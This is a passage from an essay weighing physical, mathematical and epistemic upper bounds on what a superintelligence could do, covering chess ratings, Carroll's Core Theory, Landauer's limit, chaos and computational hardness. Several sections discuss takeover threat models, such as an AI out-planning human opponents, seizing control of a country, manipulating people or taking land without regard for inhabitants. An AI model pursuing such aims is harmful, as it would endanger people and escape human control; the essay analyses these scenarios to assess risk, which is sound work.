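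Even if Davidson is right, his argument does little to weaken the case against upper bounds, because it is about when we could recognise that another being has a language and beliefs. People can tell that they have lost to a chess program without translating anything, and we could likewise see the results of a superintelligence's actions without being able to interpret its thoughts.

Davidson also accepts that translation can fail in places, as long as enough of it succeeds elsewhere for us to identify the failure. The air conditioner is one such case, because an eleventh-century householder already had the ideas of heat, water and a pipe, and lacked only some facts about how pressure affects temperature. Strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent's plans use facts we don't know, therefore requires only the kind of partial failure that Davidson accepts. He is wary even of saying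 that two groups divided in this way have different concepts, because we could often say instead that they have different beliefs. The choice between these descriptions hardly matters to the question of what a superintelligence could do.

Nagel took Davidson to be saying that nothing could exist beyond our powers of conception. Edward argues that Nagel misread him, and uses the chess example to explain why. Davidson's view rules out truths that we could never state, but it allows that superior beings might make true statements that we could translate into English word for word and still not understand.

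### Whether people can explain anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He relied partly on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run the same programs as any other if it has enough time and memory. He concluded that a more advanced mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that we could make up the difference with machines. Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether minds differ in kind or only in capacity. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by seeing whether people can learn concepts that a machine has found.

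Even if Deutsch's view were correct, it would do little to support upper bounds. Being able to understand a superintelligence's plan after fifty years of study would not protect people from a plan that takes a week to carry out. Deutsch also held that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, once they have the right knowledge. He meant the true laws, whatever they are, so his view would set a very high limit on what a superintelligence could do.

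The "sober people" on Astral Codex Ten, who answered the chimpanzee story with starships, suggest more modestly that if people have unlimited imagination, even with limited intelligence, we may already have imagined most of what we can't yet build. What remains would be "just a lot of starships that might or might not get built".

This suggestion is easier to believe about outcomes than about methods. A novelist can say where a starship goes and how long the trip takes without knowing how the engine works. Someone in the eleventh century could have told a story about a house that stayed cool all summer, but could not have described the compressor that cooled it. The suggestion is also hard to test by looking at our own ideas, because we cannot list the things we have failed to imagine. A fairer test would be to count how many of a past century's inventions anyone had described beforehand.

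The starship example also counts against the strong conclusion. If people can talk sensibly about starships before anybody knows how to build one, a description of a power can be meaningful without including a method. But describing a starship doesn't show that anyone could build one, so describing a power gives no reason to think it is real.

Alexander's experiment with o3 shows how familiar ideas can lead to a result that an observer can't follow. He chose a photograph of a flat, featureless plain a few miles west of Amistad, near the border between Texas and New Mexico. The model named the Llano Estacado, a region of about 300 by 100 miles that includes the spot, though the model's more exact guess was about 110 miles off. Its explanation mentioned the type of grass and the colour of the sky. Alexander knew about grass and sky, but the explanation didn't satisfy him because he couldn't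 see how so little evidence pointed to that region. He was in much the same position as the child at the chessboard. He also wondered whether he felt calm afterwards only because surprising things always feel that way once they have happened.

### Predicting a win without the moves

A critic can avoid describing exotic powers by saying only that there may be some plan we have not thought of. This claim uses only ordinary concepts, without identifying the plan. It has more content than "something exists" because it includes what the plan would achieve.

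We often have good reason to believe that something exists without being able to identify it. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible birthdays, but we can't tell from this which two they are. The critic's claim that an unknown plan exists is meaningful in the same way, but that gives us no reason to believe it. The birthday conclusion is certain because of the count, and the critic needs some comparable reason, though perhaps a weaker one, to think that the plan exists.

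Chess provides one kind of reason. Anyone who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat a novice. The rating system devised by Arpad Elo makes this exact. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If player A's rating is *d* points higher than player B's, then A's expected share of the points is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player who is 400 points ahead should therefore score about 91%, and one who is 800 points ahead about 99%. The formula uses only the results of earlier games, not how either player thinks or which moves they will choose, so a person can make the forecast without sharing any of the winner's ideas.

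Such forecasts work because everyone knows what counts as winning, and because the players have a record under the same rules. We couldn't use Deep Blue's chess record to predict how it would do at poker. The record would also be useless if Deep Blue had to start with only its king, since a lone king can't deliver checkmate and even the best possible player could at most draw. To forecast that a stronger player will win, we have to assume that the position allows a win, and disputes about upper bounds are often about whether that assumption holds.

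No superintelligence has a track record yet, and we may not know its goals. Even without knowing them, we can forecast that if a superintelligence wanted an outcome that opponents were trying to prevent, it would probably get its way. The lack of a track record is a bigger problem. Results from weaker systems help somewhat when the task stays the same, as when a company replaces one chess program with a better one. They help much less when the task changes from a board game to something like taking control of a country, which has no fixed rules and which nobody has attempted thousands of times.

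Even clear test results may not show how large a difference in ability is. According to Alexander, the expert GeoGuessr player Sam Patterson narrowly lost to o3 at locating photographs, and a few other people who tried the same pictures beat the model. These results don't establish that o3 was only about as good as the best humans, because a good player and a far better one can get almost the same score on an easy test. Alexander tried the pictures himself and found them much too easy, with readable place names in about half of them. Patterson also hadn't used the long set of instructions that seemed to improve o3's performance.

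If a superintelligence is generally more capable than people, that is a reason to expect it to win a contest with them by some method we haven't foreseen. But its advantage over people doesn't show that it could send a signal faster than light, because greater ability wouldn't help if doing so is impossible.

### The charge that nobody could prove such claims wrong

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that fail this test. The three work at the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems.

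Most of the essay is about whether AI systems will have dangerous motives rather than what they could do. It discusses their powers when it compares Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, because they develop "extensive theories about nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings". Barnett and colleagues object in particular to an analogy in which people try to enslave young dragons, and the dragons turn on them once fully grown, however slowly they grew up. They argue that because dragons don't exist, we have no basis for knowing whether how fast they mature affects how safe people can make them.

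The charge has some force against the claim that an unknown plan exists. We could examine a million plans and find that none of them works, and the critic could still say that the next one might. An upper bound, by contrast, can be proved wrong, because a single successful plan would refute the claim that no plan can produce a given outcome.

But the critic usually says only that there *may* be a plan, and people can answer that by showing that no plan could work. In chess, for example, a bishop stays on squares of one colour, so no sequence of moves can take it to a square of the other colour. An argument of that kind would show that the critic is wrong. Without one, the critic's suggestion can't be faulted just because nobody can refute it. The defender's claim may also be hard to test in time, because if only a superintelligence could break a proposed limit, we might find out that the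 limit was false only after someone had built one.

Barnett and colleagues accept that demanding direct evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They ask for predictions that follow from a theory supported by evidence. The argument from transistor speeds to faster minds comes closer to meeting this standard than most because it starts from measurements. The claim that "there may be some plan we have not thought of" does not meet it on its own.

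The critic could add a forecast about systems that people can test. For example, the critic might predict that within two years AI systems will complete a tenth of a list of tasks that experts have called out of reach for the decade. If the systems completed none, that would be evidence against the critic's general view. Barnett and colleagues themselves expect AI to pass through many stages between powerless and able to take over the world. They compare the middle of the range to Microsoft, which nobody can easily shut off but which can't easily conquer humanity either. If they are right about the stages, people will have plenty of chances to check such forecasts. A critic who expects a sudden jump has less to offer, because testing systems before the jump would not show what the systems after it could do.

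### The demand for positive evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad considers this claim extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before we look at the evidence and so needs very strong evidence. He says it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that our evidence fails to rule it out. For instance, Nick Bostrom had suggested that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad agrees that this is possible but says Bostrom has given no evidence that it is likely.

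Thorstad also gives reasons to expect slower growth. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. One slow step can also hold back a whole process. If engineers make nine-tenths of a computation almost instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the computation runs at most ten times faster.

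These figures come from human researchers, and a supporter of rapid growth might answer that an AI could do better. Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problems, so an AI would meet it too. That is a good reason to expect some slowing, but we can't infer from it how much. The total rate of discovery also depends on the number of researchers, and people can copy an AI system far more quickly than they can train a scientist.

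Thorstad's evidence from chess is less convincing than it looks. He cites a survey which found that computing power devoted to chess and Go had grown exponentially while the programs' ratings had risen only in a straight line. He takes this as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But under Elo's formula, the ratio of A's expected points to B's is

*E* / (1 − *E*) = 10^(*d*/400).

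Each further 400 points multiplies this ratio by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither rating nor odds is the single correct measure of intelligence, but a steady rise in a machine's rating is enough to leave us with almost no chance of beating it. The survey also found linear gains in weather prediction and protein folding, which this argument doesn't cover.

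Thorstad's reasons for doubt are reasons to give rapid growth a low probability until someone produces better evidence, but he says they don't make it physically impossible. A person can accept them without accepting any upper bound on what a superintelligence could do, since one that took fifty years to develop might still find plans that nobody had thought of. His argument matters more for how much warning people would have. He notes that slower progress would give them more time to learn about AI systems and respond, and would give rival projects more time to compete, so that no single system could easily take control.

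Thorstad also argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would be able to cause one and would want to. Hacking, money and social influence are familiar human powers, and he thinks nobody has yet explained in enough detail how a system with those powers could destroy humanity. A critic who answers that a superintelligence would find a way has made a meaningful claim, but has not given the explanation he asks for.

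## What well-tested physics rules out

A superintelligence could do something that known physics forbids only if nature contains an effect that physicists have missed. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues that no such effect remains to be found in ordinary matter under ordinary conditions. He accepts that physics is incomplete, but claims that we completely know the laws underlying everyday life, in which he includes chemistry, biology and technology. If he is right, much of what people fear from a superintelligence would have to work within known physics, since viruses, drones and computers all consist of ordinary matter.

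### Why a new force should already have appeared

Carroll calls the known laws the Core Theory. It combines Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, with the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and the other forces between them. Physicists treat the Core Theory as an effective field theory, which describes events accurately below some energy, usually written Λ, and makes no claim about what happens above it. To write one down, as the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025) for Europe's particle-physics planners explains, a physicist needs to know which particles can appear below Λ and which symmetries they obey. Carroll's argument then goes roughly as follows:

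1. Everyday objects consist of a few kinds of particle, and what the objects do depends entirely on what the particles do.
2. An effective field theory describes these particles, and the theory itself specifies the range of energies and interaction strengths in which it should hold.
3. Experiments have tested the Core Theory across the whole range that matters in everyday life.
4. If the Core Theory left out something important to everyday life, it would have to be a particle or force that acts on ordinary matter.
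5. Experiments would already have revealed any such particle or force that was strong enough to matter.
6. So the Core Theory leaves out nothing important to everyday life.

The fifth step relies partly on a feature of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can push on electrons by bouncing off them, the same interaction must also allow an electron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle, to annihilate and produce the unknown particle and its antiparticle. The theory relates the rates of the two processes. Physicists have collided electrons with positrons many millions of times, so they should already have found any particle that pushes noticeably on the electrons in our bodies.

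A particle could have escaped by being too heavy for any collider to make. But a force carried by a heavy particle has a very short range, about

ħ/(*mc*),

where *m* is the particle's mass, *c* is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a particle a hundred times as heavy as a proton, the range is about 2 × 10^−18 metres, several hundred times smaller than a proton. Effects from beyond Λ also become weaker at low energies, typically in proportion to (*E*/Λ)². Chemical reactions involve energies of up to about ten electronvolts per electron, and colliders have explored energies up to about a trillion. Anything heavier would therefore change chemistry by something like one part in 10^22.

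A light particle could have escaped detection by interacting very weakly. It could carry a force over long distances, and physicists look for such forces by hanging weights from thin fibres and measuring how far the fibres twist. They have found that if a new force acts between ordinary objects over more than about a tenth of a millimetre, it must be weaker than gravity. The gravitational pull between two one-kilogram weights ten centimetres apart is less than a billionth of the Earth's pull on either of them.

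Heavy particles can still matter at low energies if they allow something that would otherwise never happen. The W boson is about 86 times as heavy as a proton, yet it causes a common form of radioactivity. Physicists therefore also look for very rare events. They have watched enough matter for long enough to know that a proton lasts more than 10^30 years on average, if it decays at all.

### What new theories leave in place

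Newton's theory of gravity failed by very little, though its failure seems to count against Carroll's confidence because the theory had also passed every test for a long time. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory gets the rotation wrong by 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the error is less than a ten-millionth of the angle it travels.

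Relativity also changed Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object, ½*mv*², to

½*mv*² (1 + ¾ *v*²/*c*² + …).

For a rocket travelling at 11 kilometres a second, fast enough to escape the Earth, relativity corrects Newton's formula for kinetic energy by about one part in a billion. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Newton's formula gives less than a third of the true value.

According to McCullough's *In Pursuit of New Paradigms* (2024), almost every revolution in fundamental physics was the discovery of a new effective field theory. The old theory usually remains a good approximation in its own range. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) gives examples of physicists succeeding without knowing the deeper theory. Newton didn't need to know what planets are like inside, and physicists in the 1930s studied the forces that hold nuclei together three decades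 before anyone thought of quarks.

Carroll also sees an important difference between Newton's theory and the Core Theory. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, so it specifies where it applies. Newton's theory didn't, and astronomers discovered that it broke down by observing Mercury's orbit. The Core Theory's stated limits could be wrong, but a critic who cites Newton would need to explain why they are, not just point out that an earlier theory failed.

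### Gaps in the argument

Some philosophers doubt the first step. Emily Adlam, in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024), questions whether the behaviour of large things must depend entirely on that of small ones. If it doesn't, someone could know all the laws for particles without knowing all the laws for brains or machines. This would weaken Carroll's argument, but doubting the first step is not evidence of any new effect. Chemists and engineers have measured large objects very often and found no clear case in which the known particle laws fail.

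Carroll acknowledges other gaps in the Core Theory. In Discover's *The Effective Field Theory of Everyday Life Revisited*, he says that black holes require general relativity and that the birth of the universe requires a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists don't yet have. The Core Theory also doesn't include dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects how galaxies rotate. Astronomers' estimates of its density near the Sun imply that the volume of the Earth contains less than a kilogram of it at any moment. Dark matter also passes through ordinary matter with hardly any effect, so a superintelligence might learn what it is without being able to do much with it.

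A more serious gap concerns conditions that don't occur in everyday life but that somebody could create. The *Physics Briefing Book* says physicists expect a deeper theory with new particles above Λ, and a superintelligence might build machines that reach those energies. Very energetic collisions already happen naturally when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere. In 1991 a detector in Utah recorded a cosmic ray with an energy of about 3 × 10^20 electronvolts. If it was a proton, its collision with the air had over fifty times as much energy available for making new particles as collisions in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Such collisions have happened for billions of years without destroying the Earth, but we can learn little from them about what an engineer could do by making new particles in a controlled way and collecting them.

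Magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, are an example of what discovering a new particle might allow. Some proposed extensions of the Standard Model predict monopoles far too heavy for any collider to make. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that these monopoles could make protons decay without being used up. An engineer who had some could in principle turn ordinary matter almost entirely into energy, releasing more than a hundred times as much as fusing the same mass of hydrogen. Physicists have searched for monopoles and found none. Carroll's argument doesn't exclude them, because a particle can be too rare to affect everyday life and still be very useful to anyone who finds it. But a superintelligence would have to find or make one, and no known method comes close to the energies needed to make one.

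Even where Carroll is right about the laws, we can know them without knowing everything that ordinary matter can do. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducts, or carries current without resistance, at a higher temperature than any material known before. Physicists still disagree about how such materials work, but hardly anyone thinks the explanation requires a new force. Carroll lists superconductivity among the phenomena we can fail to understand without having reason to doubt the underlying laws. A superintelligence could surprise us in this way without breaking any law in the Core Theory, just as the air conditioner would have surprised people in the eleventh century.

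### How far computers are from Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. That reduces the cell's entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in, by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, they do so by absorbing heat of at least

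*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is

(1.38 × 10^−23) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

A machine that uses one megawatt, or a million joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^26 bits a second.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 arithmetic operations per joule, according to *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The energy it uses for one operation would be enough to erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If each operation had to erase a thousand bits, computers could become about 250,000 times as efficient as the H100 before reaching that limit.

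Chips use much of their energy to move data. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10^−13 joules) for a 16-bit operation, but about 600 for sending one bit across a chip and 5,000 for reading one bit from main memory. They model the energy used in switching transistors and charging wires to estimate how much more efficient present chip technology could become. Their middle estimate is 200 times the energy efficiency of the H100, with a range from 50 to 1,000. This limit is far lower than Landauer's, but it applies only to one way of building chips.

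Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of the best AI chips has doubled about every two years. If that continued, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years and a 250,000-fold improvement about 37. The estimate for present chips could therefore matter sooner than the law, although it is much less certain.

A computer could also avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover the inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) says that, as far as we know, classical physics sets no minimum energy for computing this way. Engineers have not built large reversible computers that compete with ordinary ones,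 and the extra information takes up memory.

Cooling a computer on Earth doesn't get around the limit either. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so it is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300. But even a perfect refrigerator must use 99 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300, which exactly cancels the saving. A computer in deep space could avoid some of this work by radiating its heat to a much colder sky.

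A limit on efficiency doesn't limit total computing, because people can supply more power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months. Ho and colleagues calculate that all the energy humanity used in 2021 could power about 10^35 operations on the best chips they expect, or ten billion times the computing that trained the language model GPT-4. The human brain uses about 20 watts, and *Bits per Joule* places it closer to Landauer's limit than silicon chips are. That limit gives no reason to think that a machine would need more power than a brain to think as well, or that it couldn't think better.

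### Would a superintelligence's energy technology look familiar?

Ted Sanders argues that a superintelligence would need an energy industry much like ours. It would have to get its energy from sources such as sunlight, wind, nuclear fuel or the tides. Its heat engines would obey the same efficiency limit as ours, and it would have to move energy from those sources to where it was used, probably through networks like our grids and pipelines. Sanders expects that even its best inventions, perhaps fusion power or superconducting cables, would be things people had at least considered.

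Part of this argument rests on very secure physics. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that a heat engine can turn at most a fraction

1 − *T*_cold / *T*_hot

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Burning gas reaches about 1,900 kelvin in a modern turbine, so with surroundings at 300 kelvin the ceiling is about 84%. The best gas-fired power stations already reach about 64%. A superintelligence running on the same fuel at the same temperatures could improve on them by a third at most. For this technology, unlike for computing, a firm limit lies close to what people already do.

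Physical limits leave a lot of room to use existing technologies on a much larger scale. The Earth intercepts about 10,000 times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses. A superintelligence that covered deserts with solar panels would be using a familiar technology on an unprecedented scale. If it wanted the land and did not care who lived there, knowing how solar panels work would not protect those people.

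Sanders's prediction that we would recognise everything also goes beyond what the conservation laws imply, because it is a claim about human imagination. Someone who listed energy sources in 1850 would have left out nuclear power, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. Carroll's argument gives us reason to think our list is better, since experiments have gone far beyond the energies of nuclear reactions. Known physics includes odder possibilities than the ones Sanders lists, such as energy from matter falling into a black hole, but physicists have considered these too, which supports Sanders's claim that people would at least have thought of the technology.

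### Chaos and the game of pinball

Even a perfect reasoner who knows the laws of physics can't always predict what will happen, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) notes that after about ten days, detailed weather forecasts become less accurate than guesses based on past climate. The paper argues that chaos limits some of a superintelligence's abilities, however much it can compute.

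Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between any two of them is 5 centimetres. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance δ to one side. It meets the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle between the two points, as seen from the disk's centre, is at least δ/*R*. A bounce doubles that difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2δ/*R* apart. By the time they have crossed the gap, the distance between them is at least

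2*L*δ/*R* = 5δ.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If it starts at 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, then after twelve bounces it is

5^12 × 10^−10 ≈ 0.024 metres,

or 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses.

Better measurement helps very little. A player who can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Locating it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only eight or nine more.

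Quantum mechanics allows a pinball to be placed far more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, gives as the limit even in principle. The gravitational-wave detector LIGO senses movements thousands of times smaller than a proton in its 40-kilogram mirrors. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle allows a starting error as small as about 10^−17 metres, which would raise the limit from twelve bounces to about 22. The roughness and vibration of the disks would make this precision extremely hard to achieve, so Heninger's figure of twelve is partly an engineering judgement. However good the engineering, though, making the starting error ten million times smaller adds only ten bounces.

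Critics object that Heninger shows a limit on prediction but draws a conclusion about skill. Someone who can watch the ball and correct its path does not need to predict it far ahead. Suppose a machine measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudges it back on course after every bounce. The error then grows to about half a millimetre before the next correction and never gets much bigger, however many times the ball bounces. Engineers similarly use fast magnets to hold the unstable, very hot gas inside an experimental fusion reactor. The rules of Heninger's game exclude this solution because the player may not touch the ball among the disks, but an AI in the real world might face no such rule.

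A player can also avoid chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and then aim for a ramp that scores points and brings it back. They avoid the parts of the board where they can't predict the ball's path. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits what players can do, and it does stop them from using some of the board. But it does little to limit the score of a player who can keep scoring for hours.

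Prediction matters most when nobody can make corrections later. If a plan depended on what one person would say at a meeting in three years, chaos in the weather, traffic and perhaps the person's brain could ruin it. Heninger and Johnson suggest that such unpredictability might make people harder to manipulate. It probably would make exact, long-term control harder, but a swindler can watch how a victim reacts and change the story without predicting what the victim will say.

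### Whether thought can replace experiment

Luuk argued that a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments however well it reasoned. One reply is that it could skip many experiments by calculating their results from known physics. If Carroll is right about everyday matter, we already know the equations that govern any chemical or biological experiment.

Solving them is harder, because the quantum state of *N* electrons depends on all their positions together. On a grid with ten points in each of three dimensions, writing the state out in full takes 10^(3*N*) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons, so their state would take 10^84 numbers. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms on which to store them.

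Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of the full state, and its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. The computing time of GW, a more accurate method, typically grows with the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for density functional theory and 100 minutes for GW on a material with 100 electrons. For 10,000 electrons, it would need about two years for density functional theory and about 19,000 years for GW. For some simple crystals, even GW's estimate of the energy that electrons need before they can carry a current is off by about a tenth.

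The methods people have found need these computing resources, but physics doesn't require anyone to use those methods. A quantum computer can store the state of *N* electrons in a number of quantum bits that grows roughly in proportion to *N*, although finding the answer may still be hard. A superintelligence might also find better approximations. How much better depends on the mathematical limits of algorithms.

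AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both sides of the debate over whether a superintelligence could do without most experiments. It predicts many shapes in minutes, where a laboratory might need months to measure one. It does this without solving the full quantum equations, though the problem once seemed to need a huge simulation. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Those past experiments let it replace many future ones, and no such collection of measurements exists for a type of machine that nobody has built.

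*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* similarly argues that nanomachines have no components as well understood as the chips on a circuit board. Those chips behave almost exactly as their makers promise, so an experienced engineer can design a complicated board that works the first time. Among nanoscale components, DNA is a partial exception because its strands pair up by simple rules. In 2006 Paul Rothemund used those rules to fold DNA into planned shapes, including smiling faces about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. A static shape is much easier to make than a working machine, but a designer who wants to avoid experiments can choose predictable parts.

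Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would need some experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their book's online supplement, they suggest ways it could spend less time on them. An AI might order a single bacterium with genes for making many drugs, instead of ordering the drugs from a laboratory one by one. It might also prepare for its ten best guesses at once, without first finding out which is right.

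Information theory partly supports them. An experiment with two possible results can at best halve the number of hypotheses, so choosing one from a million takes at least twenty such experiments, however intelligent the experimenter is. But an experiment that produces a million numbers can reveal far more. The agent in Luuk's simulation picked one hypothesis at a time, so it could gain little from a well-designed test of many at once.

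Some facts can't be worked out by thought alone. If someone tosses a coin twenty times and hides the results, a superintelligence with no other evidence has about one chance in a million of guessing them all. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* objects on related grounds to stories in which a superintelligence learns a great deal from almost no data. The dispute about nanomachines is over how many of the relevant facts are of this kind and how many follow from data we already have.

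In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that physics allows machines far better than those in living things. They cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel made of diamond or a similar crystal. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this design might not work, and that an early superintelligence might not be able to build what physics allows. Their best guess is that developing such machines would mostly take thinking, and that the testing phase need not be very long.

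Another of their examples suggests how long the gap between possible and practical can be. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that, at a hundred atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is several times wider than that cube and holds only about a 57th as much. Feynman was right about the physics, but his calculation did not include when such storage would be built. A superintelligence might close such gaps much faster than human engineers have, but neither side has measured how much faster.

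### Firm limits and engineering judgements

| Proposed limit | Room above present technology | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals can't outrun light | About 1.5 times the speed of signals in glass fibre | Tested law |
| Carnot's limit, for a gas turbine at present temperatures | About a third more work from the same fuel | Tested law |
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin | About 250,000-fold, if an operation erases 1,000 bits | Tested law, but only for computers that erase information |
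| Efficiency of present chip technology | About 200-fold, according to Ho and colleagues | Engineering estimate |
| Predicting Heninger's pinball | From about 3 bounces to somewhere between 12 and 22 | Tested laws, with a judgement about precision |
| Cost of simulating matter accurately | Unknown | The best methods people have found |
| Time needed for experiments | Unknown | Engineering judgement |

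Carroll's argument implies that the tested laws in the table are very hard to get around with ordinary matter. For example, a message from London to New York will always take at least about 19 milliseconds. But an AI could still run a company or an army on both sides of the Atlantic with that delay.

The limits that matter more for our safety are mostly in the bottom two rows. Measuring the slowest step can make us more confident in some of these judgements. For example, bacteria used in laboratories to make drugs can double in number about every twenty minutes. Growing a kilogram of them from one cell takes about fifty doublings, or 17 hours, and a superintelligence using those bacteria would have to wait at least that long.

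Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers make such estimates one technology at a time. They would define the technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are and what equipment they can use, and estimate how long the work would take. Critics could then see which assumption they have to overturn. Some of these assumptions are about how quickly any computer could solve the equations.

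## What mathematics rules out, and the hardness conjectures that fell in 2026

Mathematics partly determines how quickly a superintelligence could solve the equations of chemistry or find the key to a coded message. For a few problems, mathematicians have proved that no program can do better than a stated limit. For most problems people care about, they have only a hardness conjecture, an unproved claim that no algorithm (step-by-step method) can solve the problem faster than a stated rate. In October 2026, AI systems refuted three of the best-known hardness conjectures.

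### What Turing proved

Turing's proof about the halting problem takes only a few lines. Suppose a program H correctly predicts, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Another program, D, could then use H. Given the text of any program, D uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it were run on its own text. D then runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops if H predicts that it would run for ever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

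The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so, like the argument about the bishop in chess, it covers methods that nobody has thought of. It therefore holds even if a superintelligence knows a trick we lack, as long as the superintelligence is itself a program.

Rice's theorem, a relative of Turing's result, implies that for any interesting question about what programs compute, no single method gives the right answer for every program. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Engineers have proved that some behave as intended, including the core of an operating system called seL4. Raye cites the theorem in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* and concludes that transparency between two superintelligences is "in general, unavailable", but two AI systems could be transparent to each other if their designers built them from programs whose behavior can be proved.

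Real computers also have limited memory. A program with *m* bits of memory and no outside input can be in at most 2^*m* different states. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Anyone who could wait that long could therefore always find out whether the program stops. With only 300 bits of memory, however, the wait could be about 10^90 steps, which is far too long in practice. For real machines the obstacle is time, and mathematicians have proved far less about how long computations must take than about which ones are impossible.

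In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out perfect play in chess on an *n* by *n* board grows exponentially with *n*. No later discovery can overturn this. Machines can still beat human players, because people play on an ordinary board and a machine can win without playing perfectly.

### The argument that hard problems cap any intelligence

The writer Ramez Naam and the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold have both argued that hard problems would stop AI from pulling far ahead of people. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps of their reasoning, roughly like this:

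1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to a class of hard problems.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, which have small effects in the long run.
5. So even a superintelligence would not change very much.

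Step 3 is sometimes true. If each extra variable doubles the time a problem takes, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024.

Gwern replies that all the premises are doubtful or false. Hardness results usually concern the worst case and the exact answer, and people rarely need either. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. The best methods with a guaranteed running time take roughly 2^*n* steps for *n* cities, which is impractical for a few hundred. Yet people have found the shortest tour through 85,900 locations, because the cases that come up in practice are easier than the worst ones. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

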